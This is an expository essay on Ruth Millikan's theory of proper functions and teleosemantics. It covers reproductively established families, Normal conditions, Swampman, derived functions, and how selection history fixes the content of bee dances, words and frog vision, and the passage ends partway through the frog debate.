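# Ruth Millikan's "Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories" (1984) and the theory of proper functions

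## What is a proper function, and why does history decide it?

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan sets out a theory of what things are for, including hearts, can openers, words and beliefs. She then uses the theory to explain how thoughts and sentences can be about the world and can be wrong about it.

Millikan starts from the problem that hearts can fail and beliefs can be false. A heart too diseased to pump is still a heart, and pumping blood is still its job. A belief that it is raining is still about rain when the sky is clear. The heart is supposed to pump and the belief is supposed to fit the weather, but neither does. Yet a complete physical description of the diseased heart would cover only what it does and what it could do, which doesn't include pumping. Millikan wants a theory that adds nothing to nature,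 so she needs an ordinary physical fact that still holds when the item fails to perform. She proposes a fact about the past, namely what the item's ancestors did that helps to explain why the item is here. She calls a function that an item has because of such a history its *proper function*. "Proper" here means "one's own", from the Latin *proprius*, and carries no praise.

### The book and its readers

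Millikan was an adjunct lecturer at the University of Connecticut from 1977 to 1983, according to her CV (2023), and a biographical note dates her return to professional philosophy to 1983, after she had raised children. Kent Bach (1985) reviewed the book in *Philosophy of Science*, and a review in *Noûs* (1987) followed. Many readers found the book difficult. In their *Introduction* to *Millikan and Her Critics*, a volume of thirteen essays with Millikan's replies, Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) attribute this to its density, since its 333 pages already contain many of the views she spent the following decades defending. Brian Epstein (2006), reviewing Millikan's later *Language*, credited her work on functions with shaping a generation in the philosophy of biology, but thought that philosophers of language had so far made much less use of it.

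The book is also an early work of teleosemantics, the family of theories that use functions to explain what a representation is about. According to Pierre Faye's *In Favor of Teleosemantics* (2011), Millikan and the British philosopher David Papineau reached the idea independently in 1984. The word came from Steven Wagner, who suggested it to Millikan. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* also lists Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske as early contributors, though Fodor later became one of the theory's fiercest opponents.

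### Copies, families and functions

Millikan bases her definition on copying. B is a *reproduction* of A when B shares some property with A, natural laws at work in the situation explain why they share it, and the causation runs from A to B in such a way that a different A would have meant a correspondingly different B. A photocopy is a reproduction of its original because a different letter on the original would have produced a different letter on the copy. Two cars from one production line are not reproductions of each other, because altering one leaves the other as it was. In its summary of the chapter, the course handout *Meaning naturalised* (2019) describes both cars as copies of a prototype.

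Things that are alike because they descend from the same model by repeated copying form a *first-order reproductively established family*. Genes form such families, and so do handshakes and the utterances of a word that speakers pick up from one another. Hearts don't, because they aren't copied from other hearts. If a surgeon had scarred your mother's heart before you were born, yours would have come out no different. Your body copied her genes, and the genes built your heart. Millikan therefore adds *higher-order* families, whose members are alike because they were made by members of another family that have the function of making such things, in the way that such things historically came about. She also counts a heart with a hole in it as a member, since it came out of the same process and resembles other hearts because that process went partly right.

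With families in place, Millikan can define a *direct proper function*. Take an item that belongs to a family with a certain character, such as the chambers and valves of a heart. The item has some effect as its direct proper function when:

- certain of its ancestors had that effect;
- the character went together with the effect, across a set that included those ancestors and also things lacking the character, and did so partly because the character causes the effect;
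- this correlation is part of the explanation of why the item exists, either because it led directly to the item's reproduction or because it led the family to spread.

Ancestral hearts pumped blood because of their structure. Animals whose hearts pumped blood badly left fewer descendants, which is part of why hearts with this structure exist today. Pumping blood is therefore a direct proper function of the heart.

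Hearts also thump, and thumping meets much of the definition. Ancestral hearts thumped, their structure caused the thumping, and the two went together about as reliably as structure and pumping did. But thumping didn't help those ancestors reproduce, so it doesn't help explain why hearts exist and isn't one of their functions. In *Biofunctions*, a later paper on functions in biology, Millikan makes this point using the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between the many traits that natural selection may carry along and the ones it selects *for* because they helped organisms survive and reproduce.

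Millikan includes the comparison with things lacking the character because without it every stage of any cycle would have a function. Clouds rain, the rain fills lakes, and the lakes evaporate into clouds, so past rain is part of the reason there are clouds now. But raining is not a function of clouds on her account, because there was no selection of clouds that rained over clouds that didn't.

One item can have several proper functions, each helping to bring about the next. The heart contracts, which moves blood, which gets oxygen to the tissues. Millikan thinks there is never such a thing as *the* function of a biological device. The definition doesn't mention genes, so customs, words, tools and learned habits can also have proper functions, provided that people or animals copied them because of what earlier ones did. (Many readers took "biological" in the book's title literally, and Millikan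 later explained that it was a metaphor.) A new thing can also have a *derived* proper function, which comes from the functions of whatever produced it.

### Normal conditions

Hearts pump only under certain conditions, and Millikan calls the ones that matter *Normal*, with a capital N. She defines them through Normal explanations. A Normal explanation is an account of how items of a type have historically performed their function. The most basic kind, which she calls the most proximate, is the least detailed explanation that still leaves no gaps. It shows how the performance follows from the structure of the items, the circumstances that held on as many of the successful occasions as possible, and the laws of nature. The circumstances that this explanation has to mention are the Normal conditions.

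Justine Kingsbury (2006), in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, applies this to the heart. The explanation has to include the heart's structure, the circuit of vessels leading to and from it, and the electrical impulses that stimulate it. The source of the impulses and of the heart's oxygen belong in a more remote explanation. Kingsbury also stresses that a Normal condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for performing the function. A surgeon can move the blood without any impulses by squeezing the heart by hand, and a heart with a torn valve may fail even when its vessels and impulses are in order.

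Normal conditions can be rare. Sperm cells are the standard example. A sperm cell's tail has the function of getting it to an egg, but usually at most one of the many millions of cells released together fertilises an egg. Every sperm cell alive today descends from ones that succeeded, and those had an egg within reach. An egg within reach is therefore a Normal condition for sperm, although almost no sperm cell ever has one. The definition of function requires only a positive correlation, so a success rate of one in many millions is enough if cells without a working tail do worse. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) similarly notes that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, and that the typical distraction display may fail to distract the predator.

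That 1989 paper also contains her best argument that "normal conditions" has to be a historical notion. Other philosophers of the time defined purposive behaviour by what an animal is disposed to do under normal conditions, without saying what those were. Millikan tests the possible meanings on a mouse named Amos. If normal conditions are those in which Amos works *properly*, the definition is circular. If they are average conditions, the average has to be limited to some region, since the average place in the universe is nearly empty space close to absolute zero. If they are the conditions that mice are in on average, then throwing every mouse except Amos into space would change Amos's dispositions under normal conditions, and he would be disposed mainly to explode. If they are the conditions best for his survival, they include a drug in his water that stops his cells from ageing, and a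 world without cats. The remaining option is something like the conditions mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them to survive. This is an argument by elimination, so someone might yet think of another option, but anyone who wants to speak of normal conditions and leave history out has to supply one.

### Cummins and the diseased heart

The main alternative when the book appeared was Robert Cummins's account in his 1975 paper "Functional Analysis". On this account, you choose a system and a capacity of it that you want to understand, and a part's function is whatever it contributes to that capacity, regardless of the part's history. The heart's function in the circulatory system is to pump because its pumping helps explain how the body moves oxygen around. Ryder and colleagues report that Cummins also asked what sense it could make to say that an object is supposed to do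 something if nobody made it for a purpose, and that he concluded that only artifacts have functions of that kind.

Millikan replies that a thing can have a function it is unable to perform. For Cummins, something that functions as a pump must be capable of pumping. A diseased heart may not be, yet pumping is clearly still its function, which is why we call it diseased. Similarly, a can opener that won't open a can no matter how you force it is still *for* opening cans. She also objects that Cummins's definition gives functions to things that have no purpose, such as clouds. By that definition, their function in the water cycle is to produce rain, since that is how they contribute to keeping the soil moist. But a cloud that passes over without raining hasn't malfunctioned.

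On Millikan's account, a defective item falls under a standard because of its descent, not because it resembles things that meet the standard. A diseased heart has the ancestry of a heart, which disease can't alter. Resemblance isn't enough, since driftwood shaped exactly like an oar is not an oar, and scratches that a glacier left on a rock don't spell "green", however well they match the word. Nor is it required, since a can opener built on a wholly new principle may resemble no earlier can opener and fail to work, yet still be a can opener.

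Cummins's functions explain how a system works and Millikan's explain why its parts are there. One organ can have both kinds, so her account doesn't refute his, and in *Biofunctions* she complains that the literature keeps setting the two of them against each other. She does see a problem with using his functions in biology. A washing machine cleans clothes, rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. The investigator has to decide which of these is the capacity to explain, and whether a bucket of hot water poured in at the top counts as legitimate input, because nothing in the machine itself settles either question. That is harmless when the investigator has a question in mind, but it doesn't help determine what a heart or a belief is supposed to do whether or not anyone is investigating.

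Cummins had also argued that the effects of a trait can't explain its presence, because the genetic program explains it. Millikan answers that nothing has a single cause. If at least some ancestors survived because their hearts pumped, then pumping is among the causes of their descendants and of their descendants' hearts. This reply seems right, and her theory depends on it.

### What kind of definition it is

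The physician William Harvey described the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Several philosophers concluded that the word "function" can't mean anything about selection. Millikan agrees that ordinary speakers don't assume anything about selection when they use the word, but she thinks the objection doesn't apply to her definition because she isn't analyzing the word's meaning. Her definition is like a chemist's definition of water as H₂O. People identified water by its look and taste for centuries before chemists discovered its underlying composition. Similarly, Millikan claims, people identify functions by marks such as complexity, usefulness and apparent aim, and one kind of history underlies these marks in a surprising range of cases.

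This is partly an empirical claim, and Millikan allows that it could have failed. "Function" might have turned out to cover several unrelated things, just as "jade" turned out to cover two chemically distinct minerals.

Millikan doesn't always claim as much. In the book, "proper function" is a technical term designed for a particular theoretical purpose, and in *Biofunctions* she is content to treat the definition as a stipulation about how she uses the two words. Counterexamples can't refute a stipulation, but it also doesn't settle whether a creature really has purposes or thoughts, so she needs the stronger claim to deny that it does.

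### The accidental double

In 1984 Millikan imagined randomly drifting molecules coming together as an exact physical double of you, and she accepted the consequence that the double would have no beliefs, intentions, hopes or fears. Three years later the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by coincidence, into a replica of him. The replica, now known as Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson also denied that his replica had thoughts. Millikan explains in *On Swampkinds* that he was troubled by its lack of a personal past, in which a thinker meets the things he later thinks about, while she was troubled chiefly by its lack of an evolutionary past.

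It follows from Millikan's definition that the double's heart doesn't have the function of pumping, and its eyes aren't for seeing. The double isn't a copy of anything, since its likeness to you is pure chance, and nothing with a function produced it. If you have a leaking heart valve, so does the double, but only yours is defective. And since Millikan explains the content of thoughts in terms of functions, the double has no thoughts either. Many philosophers find this absurd, because the double would talk, flinch and find its way home exactly as you do.

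Millikan's answer, which she calls brazen, is that the double is like fool's gold. It has enough of the marks of purpose to deceive a very sophisticated observer, but it has no real purpose. She argues that the marks are always reliable in the real world, because nothing remotely as complex and well fitted to survive has ever existed without the right history. They are evidence of purpose as red litmus paper is evidence of acid. If such a double did turn up on some planet, it would show only that the evidence is fallible, just as litmus might turn red without acid in some odd circumstance. Searching imaginary worlds for counterexamples is the right way to test an analysis of a concept, but not a theory of what a thing is.

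The reply is right that an intuition about an impossibly unlikely case can't refute a theoretical definition. But the comparison with gold is weaker than it looks, because an assayer can tell iron pyrites from gold by examining them, while no examination could tell the double from you. The analogy shows that the marks of a kind can differ from what makes something a member of it, but not that a thing's past is what makes it purposive. For that, Millikan needs her argument from failure, that only history explains how an item can fall under a standard it doesn't meet. A critic may accept that argument for hearts but still reject it for thoughts.

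If having thoughts depends on ancestry, you can't tell by looking inward that you have any, since a one-minute-old double would notice nothing wrong. Millikan accepts this too. She calls the opposing belief, that what we mean and intend is simply given to consciousness, "meaning rationalism", and thinks philosophers have held it without arguing for it. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already persuaded many of them that what someone means by a word depends partly on things outside the head. Millikan asks why historical relations shouldn't matter if outside relations can matter at all.

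*On Swampkinds* adds an argument about science. Humans form a *real kind*, a group over which we can generalise for a good reason, because copying and steady selection keep its members alike. Swampman and Davidson also form one, because their inner structure is the same. But no real kind short of "physical object" contains both you and Swampman. We can infer that he probably salivates at food, as humans do, but only because the story stipulates that he matches a human. Swamp people in general could differ from him by one molecule, or by so many that they resembled elephants or the Eiffel Tower. This is a good reason to deny that there could be a *science* of swamp people, but much less clearly a reason to deny that this particular one has thoughts.

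### Functions without history

Some philosophers, for several reasons besides Swampman, have wanted to keep the link between content and function but drop the history. Fabian Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists two other complaints about historical theories. One is that content becomes unknowable if it depends on a past nobody has access to. The other is that content makes no difference to behavior, since a double without your history would behave just as you do despite having no content. Bence Nanay, who holds an ahistorical theory, adds a charge of circularity. A historical theory must first say which past items were hearts, and he doubts that it can do so without appealing to functions. Millikan meets that sort of worry with reproductively established families, which group things by copying and production. She admits that there are borderline cases,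 where whatever produced the item partly failed.

Nanay himself proposes that a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. A failing heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help. Timothy Schroeder appeals to regulation instead. On his view, a state represents prey, for example, when the system producing it tends to correct it whenever it doesn't match whether prey is present. Swampman meets both conditions, so on these accounts he would have functions and representations despite having no evolutionary history.

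Hundertmark objects that both theories rest on what a system is disposed to do, which depends on its surroundings. In a pitch-dark room, a healthy person's visual system no longer corrects its states to match what is in front of her. On Schroeder's view those states then lose their content, although people can visualise and hallucinate in the dark. Similarly, if an animal lives in a sheltered breeding programme where nothing it does affects its fitness, then on Nanay's view the representations that guide its actions have no content, yet it plainly acts. The natural reply is that darkness only masks the disposition, as cling film masks the solubility of a sugar cube, and that the visual system would still correct itself under *standard* conditions. But those conditions include working eyes, light, healthy muscles and an undamaged brain, all connected as they should be. Hundertmark argues that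 this amounts to a system working as designed, and that in biology design means selection. Both theories would then depend on history after all, and Swampman would again have no thoughts.

The first half of this argument is hard to reject, since both theories must account for the dark room. The second half is less secure, because it needs the premise that only design could determine the standard conditions. Millikan's argument about Amos supports that premise, since average conditions and ideal conditions both gave absurd results for the mouse. Hundertmark thinks the most promising way out is to assign functions to *types* of trait rather than to individual organs, so that one animal's bad surroundings don't matter. Defenders of this approach must then explain what makes two traits the same type, a question Nanay had raised against the historical view, and Hundertmark doubts that Swampman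 would have thoughts on such theories anyway. None of this proves that Swampman lacks thoughts, and someone who is certain that he thinks could take the same dilemma as a reason to stop explaining content by functions.

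## How can something new have a function?

A direct proper function requires ancestors, but many things that seem to have functions have no ancestors. If a chameleon settles on a leaf whose blotches no chameleon has matched before, the pattern on its skin isn't a copy of an earlier pattern, so no earlier pattern's success explains why it is there. The first can opener and the first thought about democracy also had no predecessors of their kind. If direct proper functions were the only kind, none of these things would have a function. And since Millikan explains content by function, the thought would have no content.

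In the book's second chapter, Millikan introduces relational, adapted and derived functions to explain how something new can have a function. In *Biofunctions*, she insists that these terms add nothing to her original definition and only make it easier to talk about cases it already covered. Her critics mostly dispute that claim.

### The chameleon, step by step

A chameleon has a mechanism that rearranges the pigments in its skin. Making the skin green can't be the mechanism's job as such, because green skin on a brown log would give the animal away. Its job is to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on. This is a *relational proper function*, a function to produce something that stands in a given relation to something else. It is also an ordinary direct function. Ancestral mechanisms produced matching skin, the match hid chameleons from predators, and that is part of why the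 mechanism exists today. (This is the textbook story. Real chameleons may change colour partly to signal to one another, as Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* (2025), points out.)

Millikan compares the mechanism to an adding machine, which may show 237 one time and 257,000 the next but does the same thing each time: it produces the sum of the numbers entered. She thinks we should describe a function as generally as the explanation of how it works allows. For example, fruit flies bred for many generations in great heat develop thick skins, and she agrees with Elliott Sober that the function of these skins is insulation, not just protection from heat, because they would keep out cold in the same way. But an adding machine that looked up every answer in an enormous stored table would work on no general principle, so no relational description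 of how it adds would be correct.

Now put the chameleon on a green leaf. The leaf is the *adaptor*, the thing the mechanism has to respond to. Together with the relational function it sets a specific task, turning the skin green, which Millikan calls an *adapted proper function* of the mechanism. The task lapses when the chameleon climbs onto bark. It may also be a task that no chameleon's mechanism ever had before, just as a photocopier can have the job of producing a page that no machine has ever printed. ("Adapted" has nothing to do with evolutionary adaptation here.)

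The green colouring that results is an *adapted device*. It has a function of its own, to hide the animal, and this is a *derived proper function*, because the colouring gets it from the mechanism. But a product doesn't inherit everything its producer is for. It inherits only functions that lie beyond the making of the product. As Roloff spells out the rule, a product has an effect as its derived function when:

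- its producer has both the making of such a product and the further effect among its functions;
- the producer achieves the further effect by first making the product;
- the producer made this product in a way that at least approximates the Normal way.

The pigment mechanism hides the animal *by* colouring its skin, so the colouring inherits the function of hiding it. The second condition excludes a producer's unrelated jobs. A duck's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other, so neither job lies beyond the other in the required sense.

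Matching the leaf is the mechanism's task, not the colouring's. The match is a Normal condition for the colouring because, as Kingsbury notes, a pattern can hide the animal in the historical way only if the mechanism has first produced it.

If the chameleon on the green leaf turns muddy brown, the brown skin still has the function of hiding it, although it can't. The third condition allows this because it requires only that the process of making the item approximate a Normal one "in some undefined degree". Millikan needs this leeway for the same reason that she counts a heart with a hole in it as a heart, and the boundary is vague in both cases. A slightly wrong shade is clearly a failed disguise, and skin that disease has turned grey presumably isn't a disguise at all, but the definition sets no line between them.

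### Learning, intentions and tools

A baby sea otter learns what to eat from its mother. In Millikan's account, the learning mechanism has the relational function of giving the baby a disposition to eat whatever its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the mechanism's adapted function is to produce a disposition to eat sea urchins, and the resulting state in the baby has the derived function of getting it to collect and eat them. If the mother eats abalone instead, the same evolved mechanism produces a state with a different function. Millikan's *Explanation in Biopsychology* uses the example of a duckling imprinting on its mother, Sabatha. If it is her first duckling, perhaps nothing before had the function of recognising Sabatha.

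These functions can also be nested. One mechanism may have the function of building others with relational functions of their own, as when a person forms a new concept and then forms beliefs with it. Millikan thinks that human purposes come about in this way. The systems that produce intentions have the function of producing states that bring about what is intended, so an intention to open a can has the derived function of getting the can open. A tool that someone makes to carry out the intention inherits the part of its function that remains once the tool is made, which is opening the can. So the first can opener was for opening cans, and would have been even if it had never worked. A modern can opener can have the same function both from its maker's purpose and directly, because manufacturers copied earlier can openers that opened cans.

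*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) objects to treating intentions this way. It grants that intentions have proper functions but denies that these are the only reason intentions are purposeful. Biologists distinguish *proximate* explanations, which describe how something works now, from *ultimate* ones, which describe why it evolved. On this view, an agent's intention is purposeful in the proximate sense, while the brain mechanism behind it is purposeful in the ultimate sense, so the first kind of purpose doesn't reduce to the second. The objection is strongest where the two conflict. An intention to remain childless has childlessness as its function, but it may also inherit the more distant function of helping the person reproduce. Roloff counts the theory's ability to describe such conflicts in its favour. But it is odd to call reproduction a purpose of this person's intention, even if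 it is a purpose of the system that produced it.

### Thoughts about democracy

Many philosophers have objected that teleosemantics can't explain thoughts about anything that played no part in our evolution. Roloff finds versions of the objection in Fred Dretske (1986), Kim Sterelny (1990) and Christopher Peacocke (1992). Selection may explain how an owl represents voles, but it can't have favoured any particular response to traffic lights, microwave ovens or television celebrities, which are the examples in Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (2019).

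The obvious reply is that a new concept can have a derived function. Roloff suggests that the mechanisms that form human concepts have a very open relational function, which is to produce a concept of whatever the person has just come across, so that the concept can gather and store information about it. When someone first hears about democracy, democracy is the adaptor, and the new concept has the derived function of gathering information about democracies.

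Justin Garson, in a book of the same year, doubts that this can explain very much. He compares it to the honeybee's dance, which can direct other bees to new places only by varying a few fixed components, such as its angle and speed, and varying those would never produce a thought about communism. Roloff answers that this is a limit of the dance, not of derived functions in general, because the bee's mechanism has a narrow relational function and a learning mechanism may have a much wider one.

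Roloff is right that nothing in the definitions excludes thoughts about democracy. But whether people have a mechanism with so wide a function is an empirical question, and the relation between the concept and its adaptor still needs describing. We need to know what makes democracy the adaptor, rather than elections or the person who was talking about them. Replying that the mechanism's function is to produce a concept *of* democracy would be circular, because the theory is supposed to explain what it is for a concept to be of something. Kingsbury similarly argues that derived functions only partly explain beliefs, because we still need to know why the mechanism should produce precisely this belief in these circumstances.

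Millikan's *Beyond Concepts* (2017) offers part of an answer, which Garson and Papineau illustrate with a man who can't tell cotton candy from fibreglass insulation. He eats some and judges that it is sweet, then eats some more and judges that it isn't. The contradiction shows him that he has been treating two things as one, so he drops the concept or splits it. A learner can therefore discover that a concept is confused without first knowing what it ought to refer to. This works well for things one can taste, but contradictions about democracy can arise simply because people disagree about which countries are democratic.

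### Functions without copying

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, proposes changing the basic definition instead. On his account, a thing has a function if one of its effects led to it being copied *or kept* in preference to its rivals in a population. He argues that the usual reasons for a historical theory don't require copying. Such a theory is meant to distinguish functions from lucky accidents, explain why the item is there, and allow it to malfunction, and a history of being kept does this as well as a history of being copied.

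His main examples come from the brain. Garson and Papineau imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third that makes the rat eat. Because only the red things feed the rat, the brain keeps the first connection, or synapse, and eliminates the second. On their view, the surviving synapse has the function of causing the rat to feed, though it isn't a copy of anything. Successful synapses can lead to further synapses, but Garson and Papineau don't think this is copying. Similarly, a first child may bring a mother so much joy that she has another, but the second isn't a copy of the first.

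The standard objection is that this gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances. Synapses compete, whereas one rock's erosion doesn't affect the next rock. They also consider requiring *cumulative* selection, in which later improvements build on earlier ones, but this might deny a function to the peppered moth's dark wings, which seem to be for camouflage. The reply therefore depends mainly on competition, and Roloff leaves open whether one can say which synapses belong to the same population.

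In his 2019 book, Garson concedes that derived functions can account for the functions of synapses, but he finds them a clumsy repair. He complains that Millikan first denies direct functions to anything that isn't copied, then adds a second, lesser kind of function to cover such things. In *Teleological functional explanations* (2024), Capraru wants a single clause that covers both evolved and intended functions. Roloff reports Capraru's objection that Millikan's theory has no single notion of a proper function, because direct functions rest on a history of selection and derived ones on what some mechanism has just done.

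Roloff answers both critics by appealing to the relational function. Some mechanisms plainly have the function of producing a relation, such as a match. If a mechanism's function is to match the skin to the leaf, saying that it should now turn the skin green restates that function and adds that the leaf is green. The selection history is also the same. Garson's own theory would need the same vocabulary, because a synapse that the brain kept for its effects might also have a relational function.

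This answers the charge that adapted functions are ad hoc. Derived functions are harder to defend, because a function passes from one thing to another, and restating the mechanism's job doesn't by itself give its product a job. For the chameleon, Millikan's answer is that if a trait's function is to produce a series of effects, each bringing about the next, then each stage has the function of producing the next one. The chameleon's pattern is also new only in its particular colours, since many earlier colourings that such a mechanism matched to a background hid chameleons. It is less clear what to say about a one-off invention, which may share nothing with earlier inventions except that someone made it for a purpose.

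### Learning hijacked by drugs

Both sides agree about most actual cases. Garson and Papineau use derived functions to explain classical conditioning, in which a dog comes to expect food at the sound of a bell. In conditioning, the brain links whatever occurs together and doesn't select anything for its effects. They also accept that every familiar mechanism of selection within a lifetime is itself a product of evolution, so its products have derived functions anyway. They turn to addiction to distinguish the two theories.

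When behaviour leads to an unexpected reward, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the synapses that produced the behaviour. Drugs such as cocaine and nicotine trigger dopamine release without any biological reward. Garson and Papineau think that this process is a selection mechanism in its own right. It favours whatever leads to dopamine, and so gives the resulting behaviour the function of getting the drug. They argue that this can't be a derived function, because the evolved system has the function of producing behaviour that has led to real rewards, and drug-taking hasn't led to any.

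Roloff replies that a derived function requires only approximately Normal production. The dopamine strengthened the synapses in the usual way, and only its source was unusual. The learning mechanism isn't broken, just as a coffee machine isn't broken when someone forgets to put coffee in it. If such irregularities removed functions, false beliefs would lose their functions too, and would then have no content that could be false.

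This shows that the strengthened synapses have *some* derived function, but not that it is the one Garson and Papineau propose. If the synapses inherit the learning system's further function of securing real rewards, then an addict who finds cocaine has repeated the behaviour without achieving its purpose, much as someone acting on a false belief might. On the retention theory, the same behaviour has done what it is for. So the two theories can differ on whether a behaviour has succeeded even when both assign it a function. The case doesn't settle which theory is right, and Roloff claims only that it gives no reason to prefer the retention theory.

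Neither theory gives a function to the first occurrence of a trait that no selected mechanism produced. If a mutation had given a single lizard skin that matched its background, the match might have saved the lizard's life, but it would have had no function, and the colours the skin took on would have had no derived functions. Similarly, if the accidental double built a can opener on its first morning, the can opener would have no function, even if it opened cans well. The double could begin to acquire functions by trial and error, though, even on Millikan's theory. Garson notes that she counts a rewarded behaviour as a copy of earlier ones, so the behaviour's history of success can begin after the lightning strike.

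## How does past selection settle what a thought or sentence is about?

Having a function isn't enough to make something a representation. A heart is for pumping, but it isn't about anything and can't be true or false. Millikan's explanation of content, in the book's sixth chapter, therefore depends on how some things perform their functions. They do it by corresponding to something else in the world, as a map does. She calls these things *intentional icons*, using "intentional" in the philosopher's sense of being about something, which doesn't imply that anyone intends anything. They include sentences, beliefs, desires and many animal signals.

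An intentional icon stands between two mechanisms that selection has fitted to each other. The *producer* makes the icon, and the *consumer* (the "interpreter" in the book) uses it to guide what it does next. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive, the first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Within a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer part of the system that controls movement. To find an icon's content, Millikan asks how past consumers did their job when things went Normally, and what the icon had to correspond to for them to do it that way. Diving helped beavers survive when danger was nearby, so the splash means that there is danger. It would mean this even if most splashes were false alarms, since Normal conditions can be rare.

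### The honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found nectar dances on the vertical comb inside the hive, and other workers follow the dance, then fly out. The angle of the dance from vertical corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. If the bee dances at 40 degrees to the right of vertical, the nectar should be 40 degrees to the right of the sun. If she turns her dance another 10 degrees to the right, the corresponding direction also turns 10 degrees to the right. This mapping rule covers every angle, so a dance at an angle that no bee has used before still has a content.

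The consumers' history settles which rule is right. Ancestral workers reacted to dances much as today's workers do, and their flights led to nectar only when the dance and the nectar stood in this relation. The nectar fed the next generation, so both the dancing and the response to it spread. In her overview *The Language–Thought Partnership*, Millikan stresses that the dance has ordinary functions, such as getting workers to nectar, and no special function of representing. It is a representation because it performs those ordinary functions by means of the mapping. The dance would have the same content even if the bees simply turned and flew in response to it, without thinking about nectar.

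Now suppose the nectar is at 40 degrees but something disturbs the dancer, and she dances at 50. The workers fly off 10 degrees too far to the right and, if the flowers are a kilometre away, end up about 175 metres from them. The dance was false, even though the workers responded to it just as they should. If the dance had been correct and the wind had then blown the workers off course, it would still have been true, so truth isn't the same as success. And if other flowers happened to be growing at 50 degrees, the disturbed dance would have been true by accident. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that Millikan's theory allows for such accidents, because a signal's truth depends on the mapping rule and not on how the producer came to make the signal.

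Worker bees also need oxygen and gravity to reach the flowers, but the dance doesn't mean that there is oxygen or gravity. Millikan counts a condition as part of what an icon, such as the dance, means only if the condition varies with the icon. The location of the flowers varies with the dance, while oxygen and gravity stay the same.

### Facts, goals and signs that are both

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, introduces the difference between directive and descriptive representations with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can be used as a shopping list or as an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when it is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory.

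A *directive* representation, such as a desire or a command, has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about the condition it maps onto. A thing can have a function that it rarely or never performs, so fulfilment can still be what desires are for even if most go unfulfilled and some, such as a desire to square the circle, can't be fulfilled.

A *descriptive* representation maps onto a condition that must already hold for the representation to guide its consumer successfully. If you believe there is an umbrella in the hall closet and you want to stay dry, your decision-making system combines the belief with the desire and sends you to the closet. This works in the Normal way only if the umbrella is there. The umbrella must also be there for you to use the belief to infer correctly, other than by luck, that Susan has returned it. If the belief is entirely new, it has a derived function.

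Some signs are both descriptive and directive. Millikan named them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. It leads straight to action, without the chicks forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion. Millikan thinks such signs are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure commands, since a pure description is useless to an animal that can't combine it with a goal. The bee's dance is another example, and human intentions probably are too, since they direct what we do and describe our future so that we can plan around it.

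### Why words keep their meanings

Public language works much like the dance, except that people copy it from one another instead of inheriting it. Speakers keep using a form of words because hearers often respond in a way that suits the speakers' purposes, and hearers keep responding that way because they often benefit too. If hearers found that most statements were false, they would stop believing them, and speakers would have little reason to make them. Millikan calls the effect that keeps speakers using a form and hearers responding to it the form's *stabilizing function*. For statements, this is roughly to produce true beliefs in hearers, and for commands, it is to get hearers to comply. "Hello!" has a stabilizing function but no truth condition, since it doesn't work by mapping onto anything.

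Even a new sentence is made of words and a grammatical pattern copied from earlier use. Hearers who respond to an English statement in the usual way form a true belief only if the statement corresponds to the world according to the semantic rules of English. That correspondence gives the statement its truth condition, just as the relation between angle and direction does for the bee dance.

The meaning of a sentence therefore doesn't depend on what each speaker intends by it. This conflicts with an influential view, originating with the philosopher Paul Grice, that a speaker means something by intending to affect the hearer and intending the hearer to recognise this intention. Millikan's counterexample is a child who calls "More juice!" One function of the call may be to make an adult believe that the child wants juice, but the child may have no concept of belief and so can't intend this.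 Liars do have such intentions, but their words keep their ordinary meaning. The liar's purpose gives the utterance a derived function, which conflicts with the stabilizing function of the words. A language can survive a good deal of lying and misuse, just as a child may keep pestering its parents even though they rarely give in.

Millikan convincingly explains why words have stable meanings that no individual controls, but not how a hearer works out that "It's cold in here" is a request to close the window. That may well involve thinking about the speaker's intentions, so Grice could still be right about some conversations even if he was wrong about what makes words meaningful.

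### What does the frog's eye report?

The content of a bee's dance seems obvious, but philosophers have argued for decades about what a frog's visual state means. When a small dark object moves across a frog's field of vision, the frog's visual system enters a certain state and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the wild the object is often a fly, but the frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet or a dangled bit of meat. The state might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or just that there is a small dark moving thing. If it means the last of these, a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake.

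Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that selection can't determine content. If the small dark moving things where frogs evolved were nearly always flies, snapping at small dark moving things was as useful as snapping at flies. We can describe the mechanism as a fly detector or as a speck detector, and the frog's history fits both descriptions equally well.

According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, by far the most common answer draws on Sober's distinction between what selection favours and what merely accompanies it. Two things that always occur together, like the heart's pumping and thumping, can still differ in what they explain. This answers Fodor's general claim well but doesn't settle the case of the frog. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, frogs got food *by* responding to small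 dark moving things. Both responding to specks and eating food helped cause the mechanism's success, and neither was a side effect like thumping.

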